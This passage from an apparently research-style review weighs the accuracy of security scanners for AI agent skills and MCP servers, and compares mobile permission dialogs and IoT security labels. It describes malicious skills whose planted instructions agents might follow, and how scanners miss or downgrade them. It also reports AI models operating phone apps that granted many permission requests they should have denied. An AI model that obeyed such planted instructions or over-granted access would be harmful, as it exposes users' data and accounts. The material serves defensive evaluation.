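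The same figures allow a rough test of whether the scanners complement one another. Of about 107 skills in the pool that deserved a flag, the LLM scanner alone caught 61%. All three scanners together caught about 65%, missing about 37 skills. Adding the other two scanners also reduced the share of good skills with no flag from 81% to about 69%. In this pool, the combination found few additional problems that the annotators cared about, although the scanners may well specialise in different dangers.

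### What a flag means at a 5% base rate

The LLM scanner's precision of 67% means that two out of three of its flags are right, but only where about 39% of skills deserve a flag, as in this pool. In 2000, the security researcher Stefan Axelsson made the same point about detecting network intrusions, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers still underestimate how low a false-alarm rate has to be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) adds that malware experiments usually contain a much larger share of malware than people encounter in practice.

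Suppose that 5% of skills have a real problem. This is an assumption, though it is close to the 5.4% of listings that Pandey and colleagues' scanner judged suspicious or malicious. In a catalogue of 10,000 skills, 500 would have a problem and 9,500 would not. With a sensitivity of 61.1%, the LLM scanner would flag about 305 of the 500. With a specificity of 81.3%, it would also flag about 1,778 of the 9,500. By the base-rate formula given earlier, known as Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged skill has a real problem is

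305 ÷ (305 + 1,778) = 15%.

The scanner would leave 7,917 skills unflagged, 195 of them with a problem, so the chance of a problem after a clean result is 2.5%. The same calculation for all three scanners gives:

| Scanner | Chance of a problem before the scan | After a flag | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 5% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Static analysis | 5% | 20% | 4.1% |
| VirusTotal | 5% | 8% | 4.5% |

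A clean result from the LLM scanner halves the risk that an extension has a problem, while one from static analysis lowers it very little because static analysis misses almost four in five problems. A green badge would look the same to a user whichever scan it was based on.

These figures are illustrative. The annotators flagged skills for other concerns as well as malice, and a scanner may be better or worse at catching deliberate attacks than at catching those other concerns. The sample was also small. At the ends of the intervals for sensitivity and specificity, the chance that a skill flagged by an LLM has a problem could be anywhere from 10% to 22%. The base rate matters even more. If only 1% of skills had a problem, that chance would be about 3%.

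### Results on known attacks

Some scanners do much better in tests with clear-cut cases. Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, leaving out skills whose intent was unclear or whose behaviour was risky but legitimate. Skill-vetter, a set of instructions that guides a coding agent through a security review, did best overall. Using the open model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones. If 5% of all skills were malicious, a skill it flagged would have a 44% chance of being malicious, and a skill it cleared would have a 0.4% chance. ClawHub's own rule-based engine flagged no benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones.

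Such scanners could give users useful protection, but the figures probably overstate how well they would do in a marketplace. Researchers constructed nearly three quarters of the malicious skills, and the scanners tended to score lower on real attacks. The figures also exclude the ambiguous skills, which removes many of the hardest decisions.

A scanner's error rates can change enormously from one test to another. These are the results for Cisco's scanner in three studies:

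| Study | Setting | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench* | Rules, high or critical findings | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules, high or critical findings | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules and Qwen3.6, high or critical findings | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) | Any alert | 91% | 55% |
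| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With a small language model, scanner's own verdict | 85% | 67% |

The settings explain some of the differences. *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted a single alert of any severity as a flag, and *MaliciousSkillBench* gave the scanners only the main instruction text, without the scripts. The choice of skills also matters. On *MaliciousSkillBench*, a scanner called SkillFortify flagged 25% of the malicious skills and 50% of the benign ones, so a flag from it would have been mild evidence that a skill was safe. A marketplace that publishes one accuracy figure for its scanner therefore tells users little unless it also describes the skills and settings used to measure it.

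### Where the errors come from

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind false alarms. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data. One scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because the skill sent its access key to the service that issued the key. This is an ordinary login, but it resembles theft if the scanner doesn't check where the key is going. Other false alarms came from example code that would never run, or from files that a scanner couldn't read and treated as evidence of malice.

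Scanners are more reliable when a finding depends only on what is written in the file. In the hand-checked sample of MCP servers in *Same Name, Different Server*, precision was 79% to 93% for narrow patterns such as a component without a fixed version. It was 17% to 24% for findings that depend on what the program later does with a value, such as whether text reaches the command line.

Rule-based scanners and scanners that use a language model tend to miss attacks for different reasons. Rules often fail to match an attack written in ordinary prose. In one dataset of such attacks, the rule-based modes of Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector caught 7.5% and 11.8%. In 64% to 90% of their misses, scanners that use a language model noticed the attack but then rated it too mild to block or discarded it in a later step. In 92 cases, skill-vetter identified malicious instructions but passed the skill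 because its folder contained no code that carried them out, although an agent or user could still have followed them. A detailed report may therefore describe an attack even though the badge above it shows a pass.

A small company's scans produced both false alarms and missed attacks. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran SkillSpector without its language model on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. It reported 276 high or critical findings. They read all of them and found no malice. Of the 276, 269 were false alarms, including security tools that quoted an attack to warn the agent about it. They then planted ten malicious skills. Blocking anything with a high or critical finding stopped nine of them, but would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. SkillSpector's default cut-off for its total score would have let four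 of the ten through.

### The same skill scanned twice

Scanners that use language models can also give different verdicts on identical files, because the models choose their words partly at random. When Pandey and colleagues repeated 89 scans, 84% of the verdicts stayed the same. Most of the changes involved skills that already looked suspect and had scores near a cut-off. Benign verdicts were about 98% consistent, though two listings changed from benign to flagged.

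Yang and colleagues found much less stability on harder cases. They ran four scanners three times each on 129 of the 157 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. Yang and colleagues judged 34 of the 129 to be benign. The verdict changed between runs for 64% of the skills with Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, 57% with SkillSpector, 33% with skill-vetter and 16% with Cisco's scanner. On the other six datasets, SkillSpector's verdict changed for 12% to 42% of skills.

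Average accuracy doesn't show most of this variation. It usually changed little between runs, because the scanner newly got about as many skills wrong as it newly got right. Stable average accuracy may be enough for estimating how many dangerous skills a catalogue contains, but a user choosing one skill sees a single verdict, which might have been different an hour later. A marketplace could scan borderline skills several times and show when the results conflict.

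### Ordering a review queue

Even an unreliable scanner can save human reviewers a lot of time. In the example with a 5% base rate, a reviewer who reads skills at random finds a problem in one out of 20. A reviewer who reads only the skills flagged by the LLM scanner finds a problem in about one out of seven, and that flagged fifth of the catalogue contains 61% of all the problems. A false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time, but it may lead a user to reject a good skill or to take later flags less seriously.

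Etteib and colleagues designed their marketplace scan for this purpose. They chose a threshold that had produced no false alarms in their calibration data, because the reviewers' time was the main limit. The reviewers read 359 skills, of which 131 were malicious and another 80 were tools for attacking other systems. At a base rate of 0.16%, a random batch of 359 skills would contain fewer than one malicious skill on average. The high threshold undoubtedly missed some attacks, but it made review practical.

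It is less clear whether existing scores can order a queue correctly. Koc and colleagues found that SkillSpector's average risk score was 22 for skills that ClawHub called clean and 59 for those it called suspicious. This gap is encouraging, but SkillSpector's scores and ClawHub's labels both come partly from language models, which may make the same mistakes.

*SkillScreen* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested SkillSpector's rule-based score against labels from *MaliciousSkillBench*. It measured how often a randomly chosen malicious skill scored as riskier than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Random ordering would give 50%. SkillSpector reached 62% on new kinds of attack from familiar collections, but only 43% on collections held back for testing. Xiong and Zhang favour a prioritised queue over a single badge, but only with validated signals, and they leave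 the validation to future work.

### What a calibrated score would require

A score is calibrated if it matches how often problems occur. For example, about 15% of skills with a displayed risk of 15% should turn out to have a problem. None of the scoring formulas in the previous section establishes this, so a user can't read 85 out of 100 as an 85% chance that a skill is safe.

The marketplace would first have to define the problem it is predicting. The same skill would get very different probabilities under the annotators' standard of "warrants human review" and under a standard of deliberate malice. Reviewers would then need to apply the chosen definition to a random sample of the catalogue, including skills that no scanner flagged, because flagged skills alone wouldn't show what the scanners miss.

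The sample also has to reflect the catalogue's base rate. About 77% of the skills in *MaliciousSkillBench* are malicious, so a model calibrated on them would greatly overstate the danger in an ordinary marketplace. The correction uses odds, meaning the chance that a skill is malicious divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (catalogue's base-rate odds ÷ benchmark's base-rate odds)

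In a catalogue with a 5% base rate, a 90% risk score corresponds to a corrected risk of about 12%. A 90% score is equivalent to odds of 9. The base-rate odds are about 3.36 in the benchmark and 0.053 in the catalogue, so the corrected odds are 9 × 0.053 ÷ 3.36 = 0.14.

This correction works only if the malicious and benign skills in the catalogue resemble those in the benchmark, and often they don't. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to give each skill a continuous score, and chose a cut-off meant to catch 99% of malicious skills. The cut-off worked about as expected on new attacks when the benign skills came from familiar collections. On unfamiliar collections, it flagged 56% to 64% of benign skills, compared with 8% to 11% in the data used to set it. In one unfamiliar collection, harmless and malicious skills shared a template and differed only in their commands, such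 as reporting free disk space or deleting files. The model flagged all 90 harmless skills and all 90 malicious ones.

Asking a general-purpose language model for a probability is not enough either. The models Huang and colleagues tested this way gave only 13 to 60 distinct values across the whole test set. On the new attacks, any cut-off that caught 99% of the malicious skills also flagged at least 87% of the benign ones.

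Calibration would need regular checks as the catalogue changes and whenever a scanner switches models. When Yang and colleagues switched skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4, its false-alarm rate rose from 6% to 31%. Such checks are practical for common problems but take far more work for rare ones. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, reviewers would have to read 10,000 randomly chosen skills to find about 16 malicious ones, too few to calibrate a finely graded score.

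## What people take in from permission dialogs and privacy labels

Even a well-calibrated score can't protect users who don't read it or who misunderstand it. Much of the evidence on how people use safety information comes from more than a decade of studies observing how they install mobile apps and answer permission requests. A permission request describes what an app could access, and the user must judge whether that is acceptable.

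### Android's old install screen

Until 2015, Android asked users to grant all of an app's permissions at once. After pressing "Download" in the store, the user saw a final page listing them and could either accept them all or cancel the installation. Each entry had a large category heading, such as "Services that cost you money", above a smaller label, such as "Directly call phone numbers". Tapping an entry opened a longer explanation. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. The system enforced them, so an app without permission to send text messages could not send any.

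In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested this screen on two groups. In September 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users recruited through in-app advertisements. A month later they met 25 users in a coffee shop and watched them install apps on their own phones. They didn't tell these participants that the study was about security, to avoid making them more careful than usual.

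In the survey, 17.5% of people said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of 24 people (17%) looked at the permission list while installing a coupon app. Ten others knew about the list but didn't look, and the remaining ten had never noticed it. The coffee-shop sample was so small that the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 37%, but the result was reassuringly close to the survey's. Three of the ten who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped, possibly because of habituation, in which people pay less attention to a message after seeing it many times.

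Few people understood the permissions. Only 8 of the 302 people surveyed (3%) correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. This figure somewhat understates their understanding, because an answer counted only if the person ticked every correct option and no wrong one. About half of the answers included at least one correct option. But the category headings misled people. When asked about the permission to call phone numbers, 35% knew that it let an app place calls, while 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

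Familiarity with an app didn't help much. When the coffee-shop participants explained the permissions of an app they already used, they got an average of 39% right. Felt and colleagues then asked whether that app could send text messages without the user's knowledge. Only 9 of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. Of the 21 whose app had no such permission, 11 thought it could send messages, often because they assumed that internet access or a permission about phone calls covered it. One of the 11 had some experience writing Android apps. Users needed to know which permissions were missing from the list to work out what an app couldn't do.

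The screen did help a few people. Five of the 25 described an app they had turned down because of its permissions, although two of them could explain few or none of the permissions on their own phones. Only two people had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and cancelled an installation because of them. Felt and colleagues suggest that a knowledgeable minority might still protect everyone else by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 read.

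### Requests made during use

Android 6.0, released in October 2015, moved the most sensitive permissions to run time, as Apple's iOS had already done. An app now requests permission when it is about to use the camera or the user's location, and the user can refuse without giving up the app. A request can also be easier to judge at that moment, because someone who has just tapped "find the nearest bus stop" can see why the app is requesting their location.

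Apps do much of their work when no such context is available. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones for a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected resources, or more than 100,000 per person per day. The user could not see that the app was running during 75% of the requests, and the screen was off during 60%. Many requests were harmless checks of the network connection. But requests involving 12 permissions that were more sensitive, such as those for location and text messages, still came about every 20 seconds, too often to ask the user each time.

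The phones also took screenshots at some of the moments when apps used these 12 permissions. At the end of the week, participants reviewed 423 of those moments and said they would have blocked 35% of the requests. About half of the unwanted requests seemed to them unrelated to the app's purpose, and they objected to another third because the data was private. Participants gave these opinions afterwards in a laboratory, so they might have blocked fewer requests while trying to get something done.

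Wijesekera and colleagues concluded that asking users for permission only the first time is inadequate. A person may reasonably let a map app read their location while they are looking at the map, and be surprised to learn that the app keeps doing so in the background.

The best data on real decisions comes from *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021). For the study, 1,719 people in ten countries and regions ran a research app on their own phones for 30 days. They refused 16.7% of about 36,000 permission requests, almost the same as the 16% in an earlier study of 157 people in the United States. Refusal rates ranged from 12% for storage to 30% for the microphone.

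People's reasons were mostly practical. They most often refused a permission because they could allow it later (27%), didn't use the feature (25%) or thought the app shouldn't need it (23%). They most often allowed one because they wanted a feature that needed it (37%), thought the app wouldn't work otherwise (25%) or trusted the developer (23%).

People refused 26.9% of the requests that surprised them and 12.2% of those they expected. This is more selective than general caution, but Cao and colleagues didn't record which requests were harmful, so it's unclear whether people refused the right ones. Judging by expectation would probably help against Kitchen Units, because a recipe converter has no obvious need for a folder of cloud passwords. It would do little against a malicious backup tool, which has a plausible reason to ask for the user's files.

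When installing an app, people were also poor at predicting which permissions it would request. For each of the six most requested permissions, the most common mistake by far was to expect a request that never came. Someone who assumes that every app requests every permission has little reason to read the list for a particular app.

### What a stated reason adds

Many apps explain why they need a permission in a message of their own before the system's dialog appears. Cao and colleagues found that people refused 7.1% of requests that followed an explanation and 15.4% of those without one.

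The 7.1% in that comparison leaves out some refusals. Some explanations had their own "Not now" button, and an app might never make the official request after a user pressed it. Cao and colleagues identified 540 of these refusals, compared with 1,804 explanations that led to a recorded decision, roughly 128 of which were refusals. Counting both kinds, about 28% of the explained requests ended in refusal. That figure may be inflated because the same person could have pressed "Not now" several times, but the field data still can't establish that explanations made people more willing to agree.

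*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) gives better evidence because it reports an experiment in which the researchers controlled who saw an explanation. Each of the 473 participants tried four mock-up apps. Each app asked for a permission either when it opened or when a feature needed it, and either with or without an explanation. Participants had an estimated 74% chance of agreeing when the app asked at opening without an explanation, and a 92% chance when it waited until a feature needed the permission and gave an explanation. Explaining multiplied the odds of agreement by 2.7, compared with 1.5 for waiting.

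People who saw a reason also felt better informed, but many had taken in little of it. When Elbitar and colleagues asked what the reason had been, 49% of the answers were correct and 45% were unrelated. Of the participants, 37% thought the phone's operating system had provided the reason, which actually came from the app's developer. They may therefore have trusted the developer's claim as if it came from the operating system.

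The experiment also had no dishonest apps. The researchers wrote a reasonable purpose for every request, so the rise in acceptance from 74% to 92% doesn't show whether people could tell honest requests from dishonest ones. A false reason might have raised acceptance just as much.

Explanations in real apps are less helpful than those in the experiment. Elbitar and colleagues also analysed 2,569 permission requests in popular Android apps and found that only 16% came with a reason. About half of those reasons just said that the app needed the permission, for example to "work perfectly". Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 apps in which a significant proportion of the stated purposes were wrong. *SCOPE* (2026) examined 600 apps and again found gaps in what developers disclose.

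### Labels that developers fill in

Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020, and Google added a "data safety" section to its Play Store in July 2022. Both let people see what data an app collects, and why, before they install it. Developers write these declarations themselves, whereas the operating system enforces permissions.

It is hard to know how many people read these labels, because people tend to overstate their caution. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels* (2025), Xiang, Pei and Yue report that 53% of their 190 participants said they often checked the data safety section before installing an app. In Felt and colleagues' survey, 57% said they had rejected an app because of its permissions, but only 20% of the people interviewed in person could give details. In pilot interviews for *From Discovery to Decisions*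 (2026), Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that people often didn't know the data safety section existed, so they had to add a demonstration of it. The pilot had only five participants, but it suggests that the 53% is too high. Permission lists are even easier to miss, because Google Play now puts them several taps away from the install button, as *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) notes.

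People can learn something from a label when they do look. Xiang and colleagues built a simulated store and led each participant through an app's data safety section, its permission list and a shortened version of its privacy policy. The participants then picked out the types of data that the app collected, according to each source. The table shows how many classified at least 80% of the options correctly:

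| Source | Data the app collects | Data the app shares |
|---|---|---|
| Data safety section | 76% | 55% |
| Permission list | 37% | Not covered |
| Shortened privacy policy | 35% | 14% |

People got credit for leaving irrelevant options blank, so a source that mentioned fewer types of data may have been easier to get right. Still, the permission list and the data safety section both use short labels, and people did much better with the data safety section, which named the data directly. With the permission list, they had to work out what data an app could collect.

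The labels also helped people tell apps apart. Two of the four apps disclosed extensive data collection and the other two disclosed little. After reading only the descriptions, 54% of people assigned to the first pair and 50% of those assigned to the second agreed that the app might collect or share sensitive information. After they saw the data safety section, those figures rose to 91% and 67%. This distinction is useful only if developers fill in the form honestly, because a developer who collects a lot of data and leaves it off will get the more reassuring label.

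Many privacy declarations are wrong. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study of nearly 5,000 Android apps in which 81% misrepresented their data practices. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) reviews similar findings for Apple, including apps that contained tracking software despite being labelled as collecting no data. Some developers are dishonest, but developers also often misunderstand the terms on the forms, and some report more data than they collect. Better forms would reduce this confusion, though only outside checks would catch deliberate misreporting.

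Apple later added the App Privacy Report, which relies less on what developers say. Introduced with iOS 15.2 in 2021, it shows users what their apps have been doing on the phone, as *A Big Step Forward?* (2025) describes. This evidence is harder to fake, but users see it only after they have installed the app and it has had a chance to use the data.

### Not looking, not understanding and having no choice

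These studies document three separate failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Adding detail to a screen doesn't help people who never look at it. They need fewer messages, shown when a decision matters. Felt and colleagues recommended hiding permissions that pose no clear risk, because people who see warnings about trivial matters learn to ignore all warnings. Wijesekera and colleagues went further and proposed interrupting people only when an app does something they are unlikely to expect.

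If people look at a message but don't understand it, the wording has to change. Making the message more prominent could even do harm, because more people would act on a mistaken reading. Felt and colleagues suggested describing consequences instead of technical resources, for example "use your data plan" instead of "full Internet access". They also wanted a list short enough for people to know what was missing from it. Android has since combined its sensitive permissions into about a dozen groups, but Riyadh and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6.1% of users correctly understood what the groups covered. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) documents how Android 16 silently extends a grant to other permissions in the same group, so people can approve more than they realise.

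Paying more attention to permission dialogs, or wording them better, doesn't help people who have to accept them. Seven of the 19 people whom Riyadh and colleagues interviewed had installed apps because a bank, an employer, a child's sports team or another organisation required them. They saw no option but to comply, which made them less likely to resist the permission requests that followed. These people need a way to use the app while giving it less access.

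There is good evidence that people will choose a narrower permission when offered one. Android 10 let users share their location only while an app was open, and two thirds of the location grants that Cao and colleagues recorded on Android 10 phones used this setting. For 24% of all the grants they asked about, people said they would have preferred to give access temporarily. Felt and colleagues had advised against letting users approve permissions one by one until people understood them better, arguing that this would add complexity without adding control. That worry was reasonable for a list of 134 permissions, but a choice such as "only while using the app" is much simpler for users.

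Being able to withdraw permission later is a weaker safeguard. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) found that 57.9% of users had never removed a permission they had granted. Some saw no reason to, while others didn't know how or hadn't thought of it. By contrast, Cao and colleagues found that people often refuse a permission because they can change their minds later. A refusal that is easy to reverse probably protects people better than an approval they could in theory revoke.

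### What carries over to agent extensions

The biggest difference is that phones enforce their permission lists. When an Android app's list omits text messages, the phone stops the app from sending them. Some apps have found ways around this, but the list does describe a real limit. The tools listed in a skill's header set no such limit. If a marketplace displayed them as "permissions", the list would be closer to a privacy label, which is only as reliable as the person who filled it in. Users accustomed to phones could easily mistake it for a limit.

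Some extensions are more like phone apps. If an MCP server connects to an email account through a login that permits reading but not sending, the email provider can enforce that restriction whatever the server's author intends. An agent that runs in an isolated environment can similarly deny an extension access to folders or the network. In these cases, an install screen could list limits that the system would enforce.

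Agent extensions also lack a fixed list of permissions. Android's designers could list every permission because the system offered a known set of sensitive operations. For skills, permission to run shell commands covers reading files, deleting them and sending them elsewhere. A label disclosing shell access would appear on about half of the listings that Pandey and colleagues scanned, and would do little to help users tell the skills apart. Naming the folders, accounts and websites that a skill can reach would be more informative, provided that the system enforced the list.

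The problem of unseen access also applies to agents, and may be worse with them. An agent can work for hours while its user is away, and it may answer permission requests itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four AI models operating phone apps and found that the models granted between 21% and 64% of the requests they should have denied.

The evidence on stated reasons also applies to skills, since the same stranger writes a skill's instructions and its description. On phones, more than a third of people confused text from the app's developer with text from the platform, even though the reasons were harmless. A marketplace should make clear who wrote the description and keep it visually separate from anything the marketplace has checked itself.

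The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over, because people who install skills in 2026 may know more about computers than phone users did in 2011 and may be more willing to experiment. But technical knowledge doesn't solve the problem faced by the part-time developer in Felt and colleagues' study. He understood programming but couldn't tell what his app was unable to do, because he didn't know how the system divided up its permissions. Most skills today have no such division of permissions for users to learn.

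## Experiments that gave people a single score

A summary score lets users compare two numbers or notice a colour instead of interpreting a list of permissions, because someone else has already weighed the details. Researchers have tested these scores on mobile apps and on internet-connected devices such as cameras and thermostats. In most experiments, people chose the better-scoring product more often. But the researchers also decided what the correct score was, and a marketplace cannot do that.

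### Choosing between similar apps

In the first of three experiments for *Effective Risk Communication for Android Apps* (2014), Gates, Chen and colleagues asked people online to choose between two apps in a simulated store. Some participants saw only Android's standard screens, while others also saw a summary of each app's risk. People chose the app marked as less risky 77% of the time, according to *Experts identify easy way to improve smartphone security*, an article from the US National Science Foundation, which funded the work.

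Participants had to choose one of the two apps, so a score that only made them more nervous would not have changed how many chose each. The result is therefore evidence that the scores helped people tell the safer app from the riskier one, as long as the scores were accurate. But the design can't show how many people would have preferred to install neither app.

Gates and colleagues call the improvement over the standard screens significant, but the 77% alone doesn't show how large it was. If the apps were otherwise evenly matched, about half the people would have picked the less risky one without a score. Another experiment shows that real pairs of apps are rarely that even.

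In *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* (2013), Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh tested a short checklist instead of a score. Their "Privacy Facts" display listed eight types of personal information, plus advertising and analytics, with a checkbox beside each. It appeared on the app's page between the description and the reviews, so people saw it before they pressed "Download". They tested it with 20 people in a laboratory and 366 online. Participants chose between two apps in each of six categories, and one app in each pair requested fewer permissions.

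The online participants saw either Android's standard permission screen, the same permission list moved onto the app's page, or Privacy Facts. The table shows how many chose the app with fewer permissions:

| Type of app | Standard screen | List on the app's page | Privacy Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word game | 41% | 50% | 61% |
| Calorie tracking | 56% | 73% | 73% |
| Twitter | 25% | 35% | 53% |
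| Document scanning | 73% | 63% | 60% |
| Streaming music | 18% | 23% | 29% |
| Flight tracking | 41% | 37% | 35% |

Privacy Facts raised the share by 17 to 28 percentage points for word games, calorie trackers and Twitter apps, but lowered it by 13 points for document scanning. If the three groups were the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of about 12 points in a single category, so the three gains are probably real and the drop may be too. Moving Android's own list to the app's page achieved about half of the gain for word games, all of it for calorie trackers and about a third for Twitter apps, so both the position and the wording mattered.

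The laboratory sessions suggest why the standard screen had so little effect. People looked at it for an average of 3.19 seconds, and only one person compared the permissions of two apps, and did so in only one category.

In these experiments, "less risky" often meant "asks for less access". Kelley and colleagues' result therefore suggests that when two apps do the same job, people will choose the one that asks for less access. None of the apps was trying to steal from users, so the experiment can't show whether a similar display would have stopped people from installing Kitchen Units.

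### Safety points or risk points

In their second experiment, Gates and colleagues compared showing the same assessment as a safety score and as a risk score. People in a laboratory saw an app's rating as a row of circles and decided whether to install the app. More filled circles meant more safety for half of them and more risk for the other half. People decided faster with the safety version, whether the circles appeared alone or with user ratings, which slowed both groups by roughly a third of a second.

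In their third experiment, Gates and colleagues returned to the choice between two apps and found that the safety version worked slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. *Effective risk communication for end users*, a later summary by the same research group, reports that further work by Chen, Gates, Li and Proctor did find that the safety version had an advantage in people's choices. Its advantage in speed therefore looks more secure than its advantage in choices.

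One likely reason for the advantage is that higher safety scores are better, as with stars and download counts. On NVIDIA's reversed scale, lower is better, so users who saw it beside star ratings would have to read the two in opposite directions.

A label reading "safety: 100" implies more than a clean scan can establish. A marketplace could keep a scale where higher is better, since people read that direction fastest, but give the measure a more modest name, such as "checks passed".

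Other framing studies measured opinions instead of choices. *Nudging People Away from Privacy-Invasive Mobile Apps through Visual Framing* (2013) describes two experiments in which pictures showed an app's privacy rating in either a positive or a negative form. The researchers also varied the app's user rating and asked for people's impressions, such as how trustworthy the app seemed. These impressions may influence installation, but someone who distrusts an app can still install it because they need it.

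### Labels that make almost any product more attractive

Makers of connected devices, such as cameras, face a problem similar to that of extension marketplaces because buyers can't inspect the software. Governments and researchers have proposed three kinds of label: a grade, a seal that a product either has or lacks, and a list of facts about the product.

*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) tested all three with 2,918 adults in the UK. Each person made 20 imaginary purchases, choosing one of three devices or none. The devices were security cameras, televisions, thermostats or wearables, and they varied in price, features and whether they carried a label. The researchers assigned each person one of seven labels, so people compared devices that had that label with devices that had none, and nobody saw an A beside a G.

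Johnson and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, the factor by which a label multiplied the odds that someone would choose a device. An odds ratio of 1 means the label had no effect. The third column below shows roughly what share of people would choose a labelled device over an otherwise identical unlabelled one, calculated as the odds ratio ÷ (1 + the odds ratio). The last column gives people's average estimate of the chance that someone could hack a device with that label.

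| Label | Odds ratio | Would choose the labelled device | Estimated chance of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade A | 3.56 | 78% | 43% |
| Grade D | 2.22 | 69% | 58% |
| Grade G, the worst | 0.84 | 46% | 63% |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 | 76% | 44% |
| Descriptive, good features | 5.21 | 84% | 51% |
| Descriptive, good features and a security icon | 5.46 | 85% | 49% |
| Descriptive, bad features | 2.09 | 68% | 55% |

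People understood that an A was better than a D and a D better than a G. They didn't think a label meant a device was invulnerable, and estimated a 43% chance of hacking even for a device with an A. But nearly every label made a device more attractive, including one that listed a short period of security updates and the sharing of personal data. The worst grade had only a small effect, which was statistically clear only for security cameras.

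It may be reasonable for people to prefer a device graded D to one they know nothing about, but the same preference could mislead them on an extension marketplace. If a catalogue scores only some skills, users might favor a skill with a mediocre score simply because it has one.

BETA's *Helping consumers buy better smart devices* (2025) reports a larger trial by the Australian government's behavioural economics team, in which almost 6,000 people chose devices in an online shopping scenario. A label with a row of shields made people 19 percentage points more likely to choose a device than if it had no label. For labels giving the date when security updates would end, the increase was 13 points with plain text and 14 points with an icon. BETA tested four security levels for each label but published one average per label in its summary. The trial is good evidence that labels attract buyers,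 but these averages don't show whether buyers chose the more secure devices.

Some evidence suggests that scores help users when a label shows a clear difference. *Nudging purchase intention towards more secure domestic IoT* (2024) tested grades and descriptive labels on 193 Dutch students and 278 people in the UK. It found that labels showing high security significantly raised stated intention to buy in both groups.

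### Products with no label

If a label showing bad practices makes a device more attractive than no label, dishonest or careless makers have little reason to avoid labelling their devices. A smaller study with more realistic stakes found that such a label made a device less attractive than no label.

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues told participants that they were helping a major retailer with market research and would receive a discount coupon for a new device. Participants saw a list of paired products at different prices and marked which product they would buy in each row. They believed the researchers would pick one row at random and base the coupon on their choice, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully. The device didn't exist, and the researchers later explained the deception and paid everyone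 a $10 bonus.

In the part of the study that compared whole labels, 50 people saw one label with the most protective practices, one with the least protective practices and one with no security or privacy information. They were willing to pay significantly more for the device with no information than for the one with the least protective practices. They commented that they assumed the undisclosed practices were like those of other devices on the market.

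This conflicts with Johnson and colleagues' result for the descriptive label with bad features. The results may differ because of how bad the labels were and what people could compare them with. Johnson and colleagues' label showed two weaknesses, and the people who saw it never saw a better version. Emami-Naeini and colleagues' least protective settings included no access control, no security updates and the sale of data, and participants saw all three labels. People probably recognise a bad label only if it has an obvious defect or they can compare it with a good one.

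Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini (2024), in *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers*, conclude that under voluntary labelling, makers with bad practices benefit from not disclosing them, and they recommend moving towards mandatory labels. An extension marketplace has an advantage because it controls every listing and can require each one to show a scan result or a visible "not checked" mark.

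### Finding the best product and finding a fact

Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, tested whether people could use labels to identify the most secure product, which is different from whether they prefer labelled products. They showed 500 people in the United States four versions each of a light bulb, a camera and a thermostat and asked them to pick the most secure. Participants did this with four label designs and received no explanation of any of them. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

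| Label | Most secure device chosen | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One to five locks | 88% | 19 seconds |
| Descriptive list of facts | 52% | 48 seconds |
| Shield graded from bronze to diamond | 46% | 20 seconds |
| A single mark for products that pass | 21% | 22 seconds |

The locks and the shield were both five-level grades, but people did far better with the locks. A row of locks shows how many are missing, while people reading a gold shield have to know that platinum and diamond are higher levels. The result suggests that a safety score should show its maximum and avoid levels whose order people have to learn. Caven and colleagues designed the lock label themselves, so the result calls for some caution, but a 42-point gap is hard to explain by bias toward their own design.

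People using the pass mark did no better than guessing because it can't rank products that have all passed. They also rated it the most frustrating of the four to use, even though simplicity is its main selling point. It could still help someone avoid a product that has failed.

The descriptive label did worse in this test than in Johnson and colleagues' experiment, where descriptive labels had the strongest effect on choice. Descriptive labels also work well when people need a particular fact. In an online study of 518 people, Cranor and colleagues compared a label showing only a trust mark and a QR code with two labels that also printed security and privacy information. Most participants correctly answered questions about the information on the two fuller labels, and participants strongly preferred both to the label without it.

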